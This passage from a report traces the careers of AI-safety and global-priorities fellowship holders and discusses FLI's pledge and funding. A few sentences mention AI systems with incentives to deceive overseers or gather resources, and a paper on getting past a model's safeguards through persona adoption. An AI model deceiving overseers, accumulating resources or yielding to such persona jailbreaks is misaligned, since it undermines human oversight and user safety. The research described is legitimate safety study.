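| Risk-relevant work | 1 | 3 | 33 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 32 |

The last column gives logical limits, which are not realistic outcomes. The table includes them because a percentage based on 11 people would look more precise than it is.

The 2018 class is the best guide to academic careers because all seven of its members are traced. Four of the seven (57 percent) are in universities. If the seven are treated as a random sample of similar students, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share who stay in academia is about 18 to 90 percent. The four fellows traced from other classes are not a random sample, since some were easier to trace than others. Gomez runs a well-known company, Choi appears on a former supervisor's page, and FLI happens to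 have updated Jin's entry.

Four or five of the six academics do not do risk-relevant work. Three of these (Maddison, Fong and Gauthier) belong to the 2018 class, in which nobody had named alignment or safety as the goal of their research. The typical traced fellow who stayed in academia kept doing roughly the same kind of research. If that also holds for the untraced fellows, the fellowship would have contributed to academic safety research mainly by picking people who were already interested in it.

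The estimate for risk-relevant work is almost certainly too low. Ten of the 41 fellows named alignment or safety as their goal at the time of the award, and all of them except Jin are untraced. If all nine untraced fellows in this group now do risk-relevant work, and no other untraced fellow does, the total would be 10 to 12 out of 41. Scaling up from the traced fellows would give 4 to 11. Some of the nine probably do other work now, but some fellows who had other interests when chosen have probably moved into risk-relevant work. A total of ten or more therefore seems likely, but it is unconfirmed.

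The best-known cases support this. Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, both non-profits that research AI risks. Ethan Perez joined Anthropic to work on safety. Peter Henderson became an assistant professor at Princeton, working on AI, law and policy. The main count excludes all four because they made these moves some years ago and their positions as of late 2026 are unconfirmed.

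If all four still hold those jobs, the number of traced fellows rises to 15. Seven would be academics, and between four and seven would do risk-relevant work, with Henderson as a further doubtful case. Between one and three would do both. The additions would raise the risk-relevant count much more than the number who do both, because three of the four work outside universities. A percentage based on this larger group would be misleading, however, because Hendrycks, Gleave and Perez are easy to remember for their prominence in AI safety.

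### The 2022 class and the earlier ones

The 11 fellows from 2022 were much more likely than earlier fellows to name alignment or safety as their goal. Only one of them has been traced, so we don't know whether they also ended up in different jobs.

Many of the fellows may not have finished their PhDs. Jenner, Treutlein and Chen had yet to start when Open Philanthropy announced the awards, and Huang was in the first year. At the American median pace, all four would still be students in December 2026, though Chen may finish sooner because doctorates at ETH Zurich tend to be shorter. If all four are still studying, at most seven members of the class have post-PhD careers to count.

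The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still lists the jointly funded fellows Jenner and Treutlein at Berkeley, Chen at ETH Zurich and Anwar at Cambridge, which is where they were or were about to go in 2022. They may still be there, or FLI may not have updated their entries. FLI also credits Chen, Anwar and another of its fellows, Stephen Casper, with a 2023 paper on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Chen and Anwar were therefore doing alignment research a year after the award, but the paper doesn't show what they do now.

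The 2018 fellows have had four more years than the 2022 fellows, so it is fairer to compare the 2022 class today with the 2018 class around the end of 2022, when it was the same age. Raghunathan, Maddison and Fong were then working at universities, Brown was at Meta, and Berkenkamp had probably joined Bosch. Janner was still teaching at Berkeley as a graduate student, and Gauthier was probably still at MIT. Three of the five who had finished were in academia, compared with four of seven now.

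So most of the 2018 class had already settled into a sector by that point. Brown later changed companies, and of the two remaining students, one went to a university and the other to a lab. Tracing all of the 2022 class today would probably give a fair early picture. But with perhaps seven finished fellows, one more or one fewer in academia would change the academic share by 14 percentage points.

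The change in selection gives some reason to expect more risk-relevant work from the 2022 class. But a student finishing in 2026 can also find a safety job at a frontier lab or non-profit, and few such jobs existed when the first fellows graduated. The 2022 class could therefore be more focused on risk and less academic than the 2018 class.

### Does a safety job at a frontier lab count as success?

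People who want to reduce catastrophic risk disagree about whether fellows should take such jobs. Those in favour point out that a safety researcher at a frontier lab has more computing power, can study the most capable models before their release, and can perhaps get a new method into a product within months. On this view, someone like Perez is among the fellowship's best results. Open Philanthropy's broad mandate fits this view fairly well.

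Others regard the move as a loss to the academic field, even if the research is good. A professor can supervise PhD students for decades and criticise any company, whereas an employee's topics, publications and access to models all depend on the employer. Lab researchers also mentor students and publish papers, so the loss is only partial. It is larger if the fellow would otherwise have become a professor than if they would have joined another company's product team.

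The most critical view, held by FLI among others, is that taking these jobs does harm overall. Safety researchers can make a company's models more useful and easier to sell, and can reassure governments and recruits that someone is managing the dangers. If that helps the company move faster, the net effect could be bad even when the research is sound.

Whether taking the job helps depends largely on what the company would do without the fellow. If it would build the same model on the same schedule, with a less able person in charge of testing, then taking the job probably helps. If the company can hire good people and avoid regulation only because it has a safety team, the critics have a stronger case. The careers of former fellows cannot settle this, because job titles do not show whether a fellow changed a company's decisions.

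The table shows how the number of successes would change if the goal were risk-relevant work. Each success counts as plus one and each harm as minus one. These equal weights are arbitrary, and one very influential career could outweigh the rest.

| View of lab jobs | 11 traced fellows | With Hendrycks, Gleave, Perez and Henderson |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work at a lab is a success | 1 to 3 | 4 to 7 |
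| It counts for nothing | 1 to 3 | 3 to 6 |
| It is a harm | 1 to 3 | 2 to 5 |
| Every job at a frontier lab is a harm | −1 to 1 | 0 to 3 |

How one counts lab safety work doesn't affect the total for the 11 traced fellows, because neither Brown nor Janner is known to do it. The total falls only if one also counts capability research as harmful. That is much less controversial among people who fear an AI catastrophe, although Brown would presumably disagree. When the four better-known fellows are added, Perez accounts for all the differences between the first three rows.

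None of these views changes how many fellows stayed in academia or how much the two groups overlap. Someone who wanted the fellowship to produce professors of AI safety can so far point to Jin, and arguably to Raghunathan and Henderson.

The disagreement would matter more after a full trace, because each additional fellow in lab safety adds one to the total on the most favourable view and subtracts one on the most critical. If six of the 30 untraced fellows had such jobs, the two totals would differ by 12 on those six people alone, in a programme with 41 fellows.

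## What do the Future of Life Institute fellowships require, and where have their fellows gone?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has named 26 fellows since 2022. The only one with a confirmed job after the PhD is Zhijing Jin, the Toronto professor whose award Open Philanthropy half funded. Most of the others are probably still students. FLI asked more of its fellows than Open Philanthropy did. Their research had to fit FLI's definition of AI existential safety, and recent winners had to promise to give half their pay to charity if they soon took a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

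The PhD award was worth about as much as Open Philanthropy's. A postdoc gets up to $270,000 over three years, renewed annually if their progress report is satisfactory, according to the *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). Outside the US, the UK and Canada, FLI adjusts the stipend to local conditions. Chen and Jin, two of the first fellows, told prospective applicants in late 2022 that FLI had also invited shortlisted PhD applicants to a session on which research groups would suit them. The session could matter as much as the stipend to a student who knows no professor interested in the topic.

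FLI's PhD award was at first only for people starting a PhD in 2022, according to the *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. By the time FLI announced the first class, it also accepted existing students who had no other funding for this research.

The US-China AI governance award pays PhD students on the same terms. FLI created its page for the award in September 2024 and posted profiles of the first three fellows in January 2026, according to its *US-China AI Governance Fellows*. Fellows study how to prevent a race in which both countries cut corners on safety. FLI offers earlier research as starting points, including a finding that contact between scientists influenced whether the US shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals, and an argument that arms control for military AI is unlikely because nobody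 could reliably tell a military system from a civilian one. These are mostly questions for political scientists, so the governance fellows will enter a different job market from the machine learning students.

### Buterin's gift

In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency, sent Vitalik Buterin an enormous number of their tokens without asking, so that they could advertise that he owned half the supply. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper, according to *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026). Buterin sold what he could, gave $50 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell, and split the remaining tokens between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund that paid for medical infrastructure in India. He expected FLI to raise only $10 million to $25 million from its half, because there were few buyers for so many tokens,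 but it raised about $500 million.

That year the Future of Life Institute announced a $25 million grants programme for reducing existential risk. It tentatively planned for the Buterin Fellowships to include summer programmes for high school students and internships for undergraduates, and it wanted academic awards in behavioural science and policy as well as computer science. The fellowships it lists today are all for PhD students and postdocs who work on AI. Buterin thanked the Shiba Inu community in July 2022 as the grants began, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Thanks Shiba Inu Community as Grant Program Begins* (2022).

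The fellowships have used very little of the gift. Open Philanthropy's first four classes cost an average of $229,000 per fellow, and five full years at an expensive university cost about $300,000. At those rates, FLI's 26 fellowships would cost it between $5.5 million and $7 million, not counting the half that Open Philanthropy covers for five of them. That is a little over 1 percent of what FLI raised from the tokens. FLI's share could be even lower, because it runs the Buterin awards with the Beneficial AI Foundation and does not specify how the two split the costs.

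According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Buterin's gift was unconditional, part of it serves as an endowment, and he has no role in FLI's decisions. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to charitable organisations. It did only limited fundraising and covered the shortfall from its endowment-like funds, so it could very likely afford to continue the fellowships.

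### What counts as AI existential safety

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists examples of research that meets its definition. One is training AI systems so that they have no incentive to deceive their human overseers or gather large amounts of resources, because a very capable system with such incentives might be impossible to correct. FLI considers research on preventing a program that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race valuable but outside the fellowship's scope.

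The second student could still qualify with a longer-term plan. A method that reveals a prediction's hidden dependence on race might also reveal when a much more capable system is pursuing a goal it conceals. If the student explained how to get from the first use to the second and intended to do it, the project could count as part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. Reviewers therefore have a lot of discretion, since two students could do the same experiments in their first year and get different answers from FLI.

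They seem to have used it fairly generously in the first year. Jones reported that a panel of 25 outside academics chose nine winners from almost 100 applications. That is about 9 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for Open Philanthropy's first four classes. Some of the winning topics were directly about powerful AI. Erik Jenner wanted to align "even very powerful AI systems with human values", and the postdoc Nisan Stiennon worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Jin's topic was using language technology for social good and connecting it with the study of cause and effect. Its link to extinction is less obvious, though Jin's application presumably explained it.

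Every technical fellow at FLI had to propose work on AI existential safety, whereas only 10 of Open Philanthropy's 41 fellows named alignment or safety as their goal when chosen. FLI's fellows therefore all did risk-relevant work, at least nominally, from the first day. The programme is better judged by what they work on after the funding ends than by whether they are still doing such work in the second year of a five-year award.

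### The pledge to give away half of one's pay

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) requires Buterin fellows to acknowledge its view that moving to certain AI companies, even to a safety team, is a net negative for humanity. These are companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) or superintelligence without pushing for strong binding regulation, and FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Fellows who join such a company within two years of completing the fellowship agree to donate half of their gross pay each month, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that both they and FLI accept.

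A former postdoc who earns $160,000 at one of these companies would donate $80,000 and keep $80,000, the same as the postdoctoral stipend. On a higher salary, they would keep more than the fellowship paid. But someone who has finished a fellowship is usually choosing between jobs and can't go back to the stipend, so the pledge removes the company job's financial advantage only if the company pays less than twice as much as the best alternative. The table compares some hypothetical salaries with the stipend and with a $150,000 job elsewhere.

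| Gross pay at the company | Donated | Kept, before tax | Kept, compared with the $80,000 stipend | Kept, compared with a $150,000 job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 less | $90,000 less |
| $160,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | The same | $70,000 less |
| $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $70,000 more | The same |
| $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $170,000 more | $100,000 more |

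American donors can generally deduct most of a cash gift of this size, so they would pay income tax mainly on the half they keep. Stock options are harder to give, because private companies often don't let employees transfer them.

FLI does not specify how long the donations last. Under a literal reading of the pledge, a fellow who joins OpenAI 23 months after the fellowship must donate half their pay for as long as the job lasts, while one who joins two months later owes nothing. FLI may have meant the donations to stop after two years. The pledge also applies only to jobs taken after the fellowship, so it does not obviously cover a summer internship during the PhD. It does not stop a former fellow from becoming a professor and taking research grants from the same companies.

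### Which fellows the pledge binds

FLI had published the pledge by 8 November 2025, about two weeks before the deadline for the 2026 class of PhD students. It's unclear how much earlier FLI introduced it. Chen and Jin set out the terms for the 2023 class without mentioning a pledge. A year later, mmfli's Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Existential Safety Fellowships* did the same for the 2024 class. But these omissions are weak evidence that there was no pledge at the time, because ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships* also leaves out the pledge, which was on FLI's own page by then.

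Fellows make the pledge when they accept the award, so FLI could not easily impose it on people who had accepted without it. The class of 2026 presumably had to sign it, and the classes of 2022 to 2024 probably did not. It is unclear whether the class of 2025 had to. FLI does not include the pledge in the terms of the governance award.

On that reading, the only people the pledge definitely covers are Joie Zhang, Lisa Thiergart and Yawen Duan. If they take the full five years, their two-year windows will open in 2031 and close in 2033. So the pledge has had almost no chance to affect where anyone works, although it may already have affected who applied.

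### Is the pledge a good idea?

FLI says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A student who hopes to work at Google DeepMind has a reason not to publish work that would annoy the company. The pledge makes that future job less lucrative, which weakens this incentive throughout the PhD, even for students who never join a company. FLI is at least consistent, since it takes no donations from AI companies.

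The main objection to the pledge is that it discourages good people from doing safety work where it may be needed most. It applies equally to someone who tests a new model for dangerous behaviour and someone who makes the model more powerful. If FLI is wrong about safety teams, it is asking its fellows to sacrifice a lot to do useful work.

FLI does not appear to have responded to this in public, but a fairly good answer would be that the pledge doesn't forbid anything. A fellow who is convinced that a job at Anthropic would reduce the risk can take it and give half the salary to a charity working on the same problem. The fellow would lose money, but efforts to reduce the risk need not suffer. This answer is less persuasive for people with children or debts, who may be unable to afford the donation.

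It also isn't clear that the pledge makes fellows much more independent. Former fellows who keep half of a large salary and half of their stock options still gain financially when the company does. People who think well of safety teams may not apply, which would leave FLI with fellows who already agreed with it. They would have fewer ties to the companies but might be less willing to disagree with their funder.

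### Who the fellows are

FLI's lists from October 2026 give these numbers:

| Class | Technical PhD | Postdoc | US-China governance PhD | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| All | 17 | 4 | 5 | 26 |

The first class was by far the largest, partly because Open Philanthropy paid half the cost of five of its eight PhD fellows. But FLI's share alone would have covered five and a half full awards, about twice as many as in any later class of technical PhD students. FLI does not explain the drop. Lack of money is an unlikely reason, given the size of the gift.

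In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed Duan as a member of the class of 2023, at Cambridge. By October it listed Duan in the class of 2026, at Oxford, alongside the newcomers Zhang and Thiergart. Duan may have deferred the award or started a new PhD with a new fellowship, or FLI may have corrected a mistake. If Duan did hold a fellowship from 2023, the class of 2023 had three PhD students and the class of 2026 has only two new ones.

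Like Open Philanthropy, FLI mostly supported students at famous universities. It lists 17 technical PhD fellows, including six at Berkeley, three at Oxford and two at Stanford. The five governance fellows are at five different universities in Britain, Denmark and the US.

### Where the fellows went

Twenty-one fellows held awards from FLI alone, and five held joint awards with Open Philanthropy. As with the untraced Open Phil fellows, the evidence doesn't show where the 21 FLI-only fellows work now. FLI says its fellows have gone on to join leading institutions, but Jin's professorship is the only later post it lists.

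The universities on FLI's list are a poor guide to where fellows are now. Of the eight PhD students in the first class, only Jin has a different university listed in 2026 than in July 2022. The table therefore shows where the fellows held or planned to hold their awards. The last column assumes that they started in the autumn of their class year and used the full five years, or three for postdocs.

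| Fellow | Award | Class | University listed by FLI | Funding would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Casper | Technical PhD | 2022 | MIT | 2027 |
| Erik Jones | Technical PhD | 2022 | Berkeley | 2027 |
| Alexander Pan | Technical PhD | 2022 | Berkeley | 2027 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | Technical PhD | 2023 | Carnegie Mellon | 2028 |
| Kayo Yin | Technical PhD | 2023 | Berkeley | 2028 |
| Luke Bailey | Technical PhD | 2024 | Stanford | 2029 |
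| Angira Sharma | Technical PhD | 2024 | Oxford | 2029 |
| Samyak Jain | Technical PhD | 2025 | Berkeley | 2030 |
| Jared Moore | Technical PhD | 2025 | Stanford | 2030 |
| Yawen Duan | Technical PhD | 2026 | Oxford | 2031 |
| Lisa Thiergart | Technical PhD | 2026 | Oxford | 2031 |
| Joie Zhang | Technical PhD | 2026 | Washington | 2031 |
| Nisan Stiennon | Postdoc | 2022 | Berkeley | 2025 |
| Peter S. Park | Postdoc | 2023 | MIT | 2026 |
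| Ekdeep Singh Lubana | Postdoc | 2024 | Not given | 2027 |
| Nandi Schoots | Postdoc | 2024 | Oxford | 2027 |
| Kayla Blomquist | Governance PhD | 2025 | Oxford | 2030 |
| John Ferguson | Governance PhD | 2025 | Cambridge | 2030 |
| Ruofei Wang | Governance PhD | 2025 | Southern Denmark | 2030 |
| Oskar Galeev | Governance PhD | 2026 | Johns Hopkins | 2031 |
| Kristy Loke | Governance PhD | 2026 | King's College London | 2031 |

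On this schedule, all 17 PhD students would still be studying in December 2026. Some have probably finished, because FLI also accepted people partway through a PhD, and British doctorates tend to be shorter than American ones. The ten fellows from 2025 and 2026 are very likely still students, as few people with only a year left would apply for five years of funding. So the number still studying is probably between 10 and 17. Perhaps the best guess is 14, which assumes that the four fellows from 2023 and 2024 are still studying and the three from 2022 are not.

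That leaves at most about seven PhD students who could have taken a job by now, plus the postdocs. Stiennon's funding should have ended by autumn 2025 and Park's by autumn 2026, so they are the first fellows to check when asking whether FLI's fellows stay in universities, though two people would prove very little. All seven members of the first Open Phil class have finished, but FLI's programme is too young for a useful comparison, which will probably have to wait until around 2030.

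For now, the fellows' research is the best evidence of what they did with the money. FLI credits its technical PhD fellows with 15 papers, but 11 are from Jin's lab. The other four all date from 2023. Casper contributed to three of them. One is about finding harmful behaviour in a language model without knowing in advance what to look for, another is about getting past a model's safeguards by having it adopt a persona, and the third is the paper with Chen and Anwar on the limits of learning from human feedback. Duan worked on the fourth, a long survey of AI alignment.

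FLI links only 5 of its 17 technical PhD fellows to any results, and it lists none for the postdocs. The list is surely incomplete, since students at Berkeley and Stanford rarely go three years without publishing. It shows that Casper and Duan were working on AI safety around the time FLI supported them or shortly before, but not whether they would have done that work anyway.

### The pause, and Buterin's break with FLI's politics

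The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accepted no applications in autumn 2026 for any of the three awards. It describes this as a pause "to reflect on the program and reassess its direction for the future" and gives no date for a return. In the same notice, FLI says it is immensely proud of the fellows and mentions no problem with the programme. The notice doesn't cover what happens to students partway through a five-year award, but they presumably keep their funding, since FLI was still adding new fellows to its list after announcing the pause.

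On 13 March 2026, Buterin distanced himself from FLI's political work in a post on X. When he made the gift, FLI had shown him a plan that covered all the major existential risks, along with efforts to promote peace and help people find out what is true. He wrote that FLI had since made cultural and political action its main method. According to Malwa, Buterin also reported FLI's justification, which was that advanced AI is coming fast and someone has to counter the lobbying budgets of the big AI companies.

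Buterin worried that large, coordinated political spending can backfire and might "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile", as quoted in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?*. His example was FLI's approach to biological weapons, which relies on AI models and DNA-making machines that refuse dangerous requests. He argued that because people can get around such refusals, the next step might be to ban open-source AI, and the step after that to help a single trusted company dominate the world. He also pointed out that governments tend to exempt their own national security agencies from the rules, although these agencies can be a source of the danger.

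He still praised FLI's research on preventing AI from concentrating power and its recent support for a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI, which he said had united conservatives, progressives and libertarians. He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public. FLI did not immediately reply to CoinDesk's request for comment.

Neither account of the post mentions any complaint about the fellowships, which are much closer than political campaigns to what Buterin thought he was paying for. FLI's notice of the pause was online by 2 April, less than three weeks after the post, but may have gone up earlier. There is no evidence that either event led to the other.

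## What did the global priorities fellowships offer, and where did their fellows go?

The Global Priorities Fellowship paid £5,000 a year, so nearly all its fellows needed another way to pay for their PhDs. The Forethought Foundation lists 37 people in its 2022 class, and current jobs are confirmed for only two of them. Basil Halperin is an economics professor who studies AI, and David Rhys Bernard left academia to work for a grantmaker. Nicholas Emery-Xu is probably finishing a doctorate. The current occupations of the other 34 are unconfirmed.

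### Schemes that are easy to confuse

The Forethought Foundation originally offered more than the £5,000. In its 2018 advert, it let fellows extend the stipend until they finished their degrees, and said they would have a good chance of getting full PhD funding through a separate application open only to fellows. It suggested spending the stipend on expenses such as conference fees and computer equipment. By 2022 fellows could renew only once, and the joint call with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) did not mention full funding. Forethought does not appear to have published how many fellows, if any, received it. They would be the most interesting fellows to trace, since funding a whole PhD is much more likely to change someone's career than paying for equipment.

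The Global Priorities Institute's (GPI's) Early Career Conference Programme paid for a visit to Oxford. For the 2022 edition, GPI asked for a one-page proposal and encouraged participants to try a new project, so it probably didn't want them to spend the month revising a thesis chapter. Everyone it accepted also became a Forethought fellow unless they opted out, so the same person may list either award, or both, for the same summer. Owen Clifton, a Canadian philosopher in Forethought's 2022 class, spent that June at GPI, and Queen's University uses GPI's name for the merged scheme when it refers to his award.

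After the merger, GPI expected fellows to do less in the four weeks and more in the following year. Its 2023 call, *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*, asked fellows to leave with a plan for a research project. Those who completed the research could present it at GPI's workshop the next June, with a prize for the best paper. This was more realistic, because four weeks is very little time to write a paper in philosophy or economics. GPI would also have learned which fellows had continued their research, but it does not appear to have published that either.

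The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) fully funded a few doctoral students at Oxford. According to GPI's *The Parfit Scholarship*, philosophers received at least £19,000 a year for three years, plus fees. Students who already had funding for the first three years could use the scholarship for a fourth. Economists could receive the Atkinson Scholarship, with GPI paying for the first two years and Oxford's economics department for the remaining one to three. GPI awarded both scholarships from 2019 to 2023, up to two a year in total, so there were at most ten scholars.

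GPI also awarded separate prizes named after the same two people, the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson. GPI's *The winner of the Derek Parfit Memorial Prize has been announced* describes a £5,000 annual award for students already at Oxford, who would also spend a term on a project at GPI. The 2019 winners were Tomi Francis in philosophy and Itzhak Rasooly in economics, according to GPI's *Memorial Prize Winners announced*.

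| Award | Open to | Value to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Fellowship, 2022 terms | Students at any university | Up to £10,000 over two years |
| Memorial prizes, 2019 | Current Oxford students | Up to £15,000 over nine terms |
| Parfit Scholarship | New Oxford doctoral students in philosophy | At least £57,000 over three years, plus fees |
| Atkinson Scholarship | New Oxford graduate students in economics | Full funding for three to five years, including at least £38,000 from GPI for living costs |

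The money that covered one Parfit scholar's living costs would have paid a year's stipend for 11 Forethought fellows. The scholarship could bring someone into a PhD who would otherwise have taken a job, but the fellowship's stipend was too small to do that. The fellowship had to influence students in other ways, such as by introducing them to researchers with similar interests or persuading them that a question was worth a thesis chapter.

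The program was at least cheap. A year's stipends for the 36 members of the 2022 class who were not yet postdocs would have cost at most £180,000, or about $226,000 at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy recorded for its grant to Forethought. That is roughly the cost of one Open Phil AI fellow. The figure leaves out travel, lodging and the time of GPI's researchers, which may have cost more than the stipends. Even so, Forethought could justify its spending with a much lower success rate per fellow than Open Philanthropy could.

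### The first fellows

Forethought advertised five places for 2019 but took at least 14 people. Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* for 2019 reports that 14 fellows returned for a second year, of whom ten were mainly economists and four were philosophers.

Many were working on GPI's questions before they received any money. In July 2019, two months before the first stipends were due, at least ten of the 14 gave talks at the *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, a joint event of GPI and Forethought.

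Zach Groff had found an error in an influential 1995 model which implied that wild animals probably suffer more than they enjoy life. With the error fixed, the model gives no clear answer. Danny Bressler added deaths from global warming to a standard economic model of climate change and found that they tripled the estimated loss of welfare. Hayden Wilkinson argued that if the universe is infinite as well as chaotic, the usual ways of comparing outcomes cannot rank any of our possible actions, which would leave longtermism without a justification. He thought we could avoid this conclusion only by giving up some moral principles that people value strongly.

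Ben Grodeck ran a laboratory experiment on a puzzle from philosophy. A policy that affects the distant future also changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. If we choose a bad policy, the people who live with it would not have existed under a better one, so it is hard to say we harmed them. Grodeck had subjects divide money with a recipient whose identity depended on the choice they made. They gave significantly less than in the ordinary version of the game. Most of the difference came from people who seemed to be looking for an excuse to keep the money, and little came from sincere moral disagreement.

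Forethought had presumably told the fellows about their awards by then, and the invitation to speak may have pushed some of them to finish a draft. But Forethought had mostly chosen people who already cared about these questions.

Three of the 14 have a known later post. Wilkinson, who had been a PhD student, was a postdoc at GPI by June 2022, according to an archived copy of Global Priorities Institute's *Our team*. The same list includes Philip Trammell as an Atkinson Scholar, so Trammell held both the small award and the large one. Trammell was studying whether philanthropists should let their money grow for centuries before spending it, and appears as a research affiliate based at Stanford on the last *Our team* list before GPI closed. Brian Jabarian, who studies AI's effects on the economy, was due to become an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon in September 2026, according to Jabarian's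 *Selected Recent News*.

All three were in academia at last report, but that is little evidence of where the other 11 went. Wilkinson and Trammell are easy to find because GPI kept them on its own lists. A fellow who took a job at a bank in 2021 would not appear there.

### The 2022 class

By 2022 Forethought was reaching people whose work was much further from GPI's core interests. Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* for that year lists 34 people doing or about to start a doctorate, two master's students and one postdoc, Ross Pain. They came from 22 universities. Oxford, Cambridge and MIT had four each, so the fellows were less concentrated at a few universities than those in the AI fellowships, where about half the students were at two or three.

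The table shows how many of the 37 biographies mention a topic central to GPI's agenda: the long-run future, future generations, catastrophic risk, effective altruism, or what to do about tiny chances of enormous value.

| Field | Fellows | Biography mentions a central question | Some other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 19 | 5 | Portfolio management, monetary policy, staffing in government |
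| Philosophy | 15 | 8 | Psychiatry, clinical trials, what follows if nothing matters |
| Politics | 1 | 0 | Earthquakes and tsunamis |
| Psychology | 1 | 1 | Correcting for publication bias |
| Law | 1 | 0 | Legal personhood |
| All | 37 | 14 | |

The fellows' interests varied in how closely they related to longtermism. Karri Heikkinen was about to start a PhD on longtermism and population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how many people should exist and how well off they should be. Maximilian Maier was studying the psychology of existential risk. Other fellows had less closely related interests. Caleb Maresca used reinforcement learning to choose investments, and Urte Laukaityte was interested in placebo treatments.

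These counts depend on which topics count. Including animal welfare and economic growth would add Daniel Goldsworthy, a lawyer who publishes on animal welfare, and Halperin, who listed long-run growth as an interest. Gah-Kai Leung's work on earthquakes also has something in common with research on larger disasters, because both concern how much a society should spend on a rare event that may never happen.

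By the same test, nine of the 14 fellows listed from 2019 qualify, compared with 14 of 37 in 2022. But the fellows listed from 2019 had all chosen to renew, and those who renewed were probably the keenest. Forethought may have taken just as many outsiders in 2019 and lost them after a year.

Forethought had said from the beginning that applicants needed no experience of global priorities research and that it wanted people who were new to the field. A student who has already written three papers on longtermism has less room to change, and someone from a mainstream part of economics may one day have more influence over economists than a specialist would. But a newcomer also has strong reasons to stay in their old subject, including their adviser, thesis and job market, and £5,000 is a small incentive to leave it. The case for funding newcomers, such as someone who studies portfolio management,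 depends on some of them changing what they do, and the biographies from 2022 cannot show whether any did.

Complete lists of Forethought's fellows for 2020, 2021 and the merged programme of 2023 do not seem to be available, though some fellows can be identified individually. Fırat Akova, who finished a PhD on effective altruism at Warwick in 2021, held the Forethought fellowship and also studied the political representation of future generations in GPI's visiting programme, according to PhilPeople's *Fırat Akova*. The total number of fellows is unknown, but it is at least 52.

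### What became of the 2022 fellows

Halperin's career is probably what Forethought hoped for when it took on a newcomer. He finished a PhD at MIT in 2024, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Basil Halperin*, and spent a year at the lab as a postdoc. His 2022 biography did not mention AI, but he is now an assistant professor who works on monetary policy and on what AI means for economic growth, according to University of Virginia's *Basil Halperin*.

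Basil Halperin shared a debate on his social media page about one of his predictions, that interest rates should rise if people expect human-level AI. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save today. If enough people thought either was likely, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to get them to lend. Economists can therefore use long-term interest rates to check whether investors take these predictions seriously. An ordinary macroeconomist can work on this question about the long-run future, and funding that work would hardly look eccentric now.

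Halperin has also worked with Trammell, a fellow from the first class. RePEc's *Basil Halperin* lists a paper on forecasting AI's economic effects by a large team that includes them both. They may have met through Oxford, but as economists interested in AI and growth, they could easily have met without it.

Bernard's case is nearly the reverse, as he was committed to the subject before the fellowship but left academia soon after his PhD. Fulbright's *David Bernard*, written before he went to Berkeley for 2021–22, mentions earlier jobs at three effective altruism organisations and a plan to continue in academia. He defended his thesis in September 2023, according to Paris School of Economics' *David Rhys Bernard*. After a period at the research group Rethink Priorities, he joined what is now Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that had supported Forethought, in January 2024. Coefficient Giving's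 *David Bernard* gives his field as capacity building for global catastrophic risks, or roughly, getting more people and organisations to work on them.

His research was useful for anyone who cares about long-term effects. Suppose a government wants to know whether giving cash to poor families raises their children's earnings as adults. An experiment would take at least 20 years. Bernard's alternative, which he presented at the 2019 workshop, is to measure the effect on something that shows up sooner, such as test scores at age 11, and then estimate the effect on income using other data on how test scores relate to adult income. The method can give a badly wrong answer if the cash affects income in some way that test scores don't capture. He was still working on the problem in 2023, when GPI published a working paper on it by him and two of its researchers.

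Bernard therefore does risk-relevant work but has not stayed in academia. His employer has far more money than any university department in the field.

In 2022, Emery-Xu was in the second year of a PhD at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). UCLA still lists him in its economics department, without a title, but he would now be in his sixth or seventh year and may have finished. According to his *Publications*, he co-wrote articles in 2024 on the international governance of AI and on the economic effects of using AI in research. One of his two 2025 papers is about computing hardware and productivity, and the other is about cloud computing in firms. These could be an early sign of drift towards the mainstream, although computing and innovation were among his interests from the start.

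The philosophers' publications are better documented than their jobs. Leora Sung, who was at University College London in 2022, published an article on time bias and altruism in 2024 in *Mind*, one of the most selective journals in philosophy, which would help with a job in any department. Harry Lloyd, at Yale, had written a GPI working paper in 2021, before the 2022 class began, defending the view that we owe more to people who are closer to us in time. Heikkinen published a GPI working paper in 2022 on whether strong longtermism survives if one refuses to add up small benefits to very many people. The current posts of all three are unconfirmed.

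Clifton returned to GPI as a visitor in 2023. Queen's University reported that GPI had invited only a couple of former fellows back that year, when its guests also included established philosophers such as Alan Hájek and Richard Pettigrew. Clifton's 2022 project was about what we owe future generations if morality is more than producing the best results, and the invitation suggests that GPI thought the project was going well.

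### How many stayed

| Fellow | Class | Latest known position | In academia | Works on global priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
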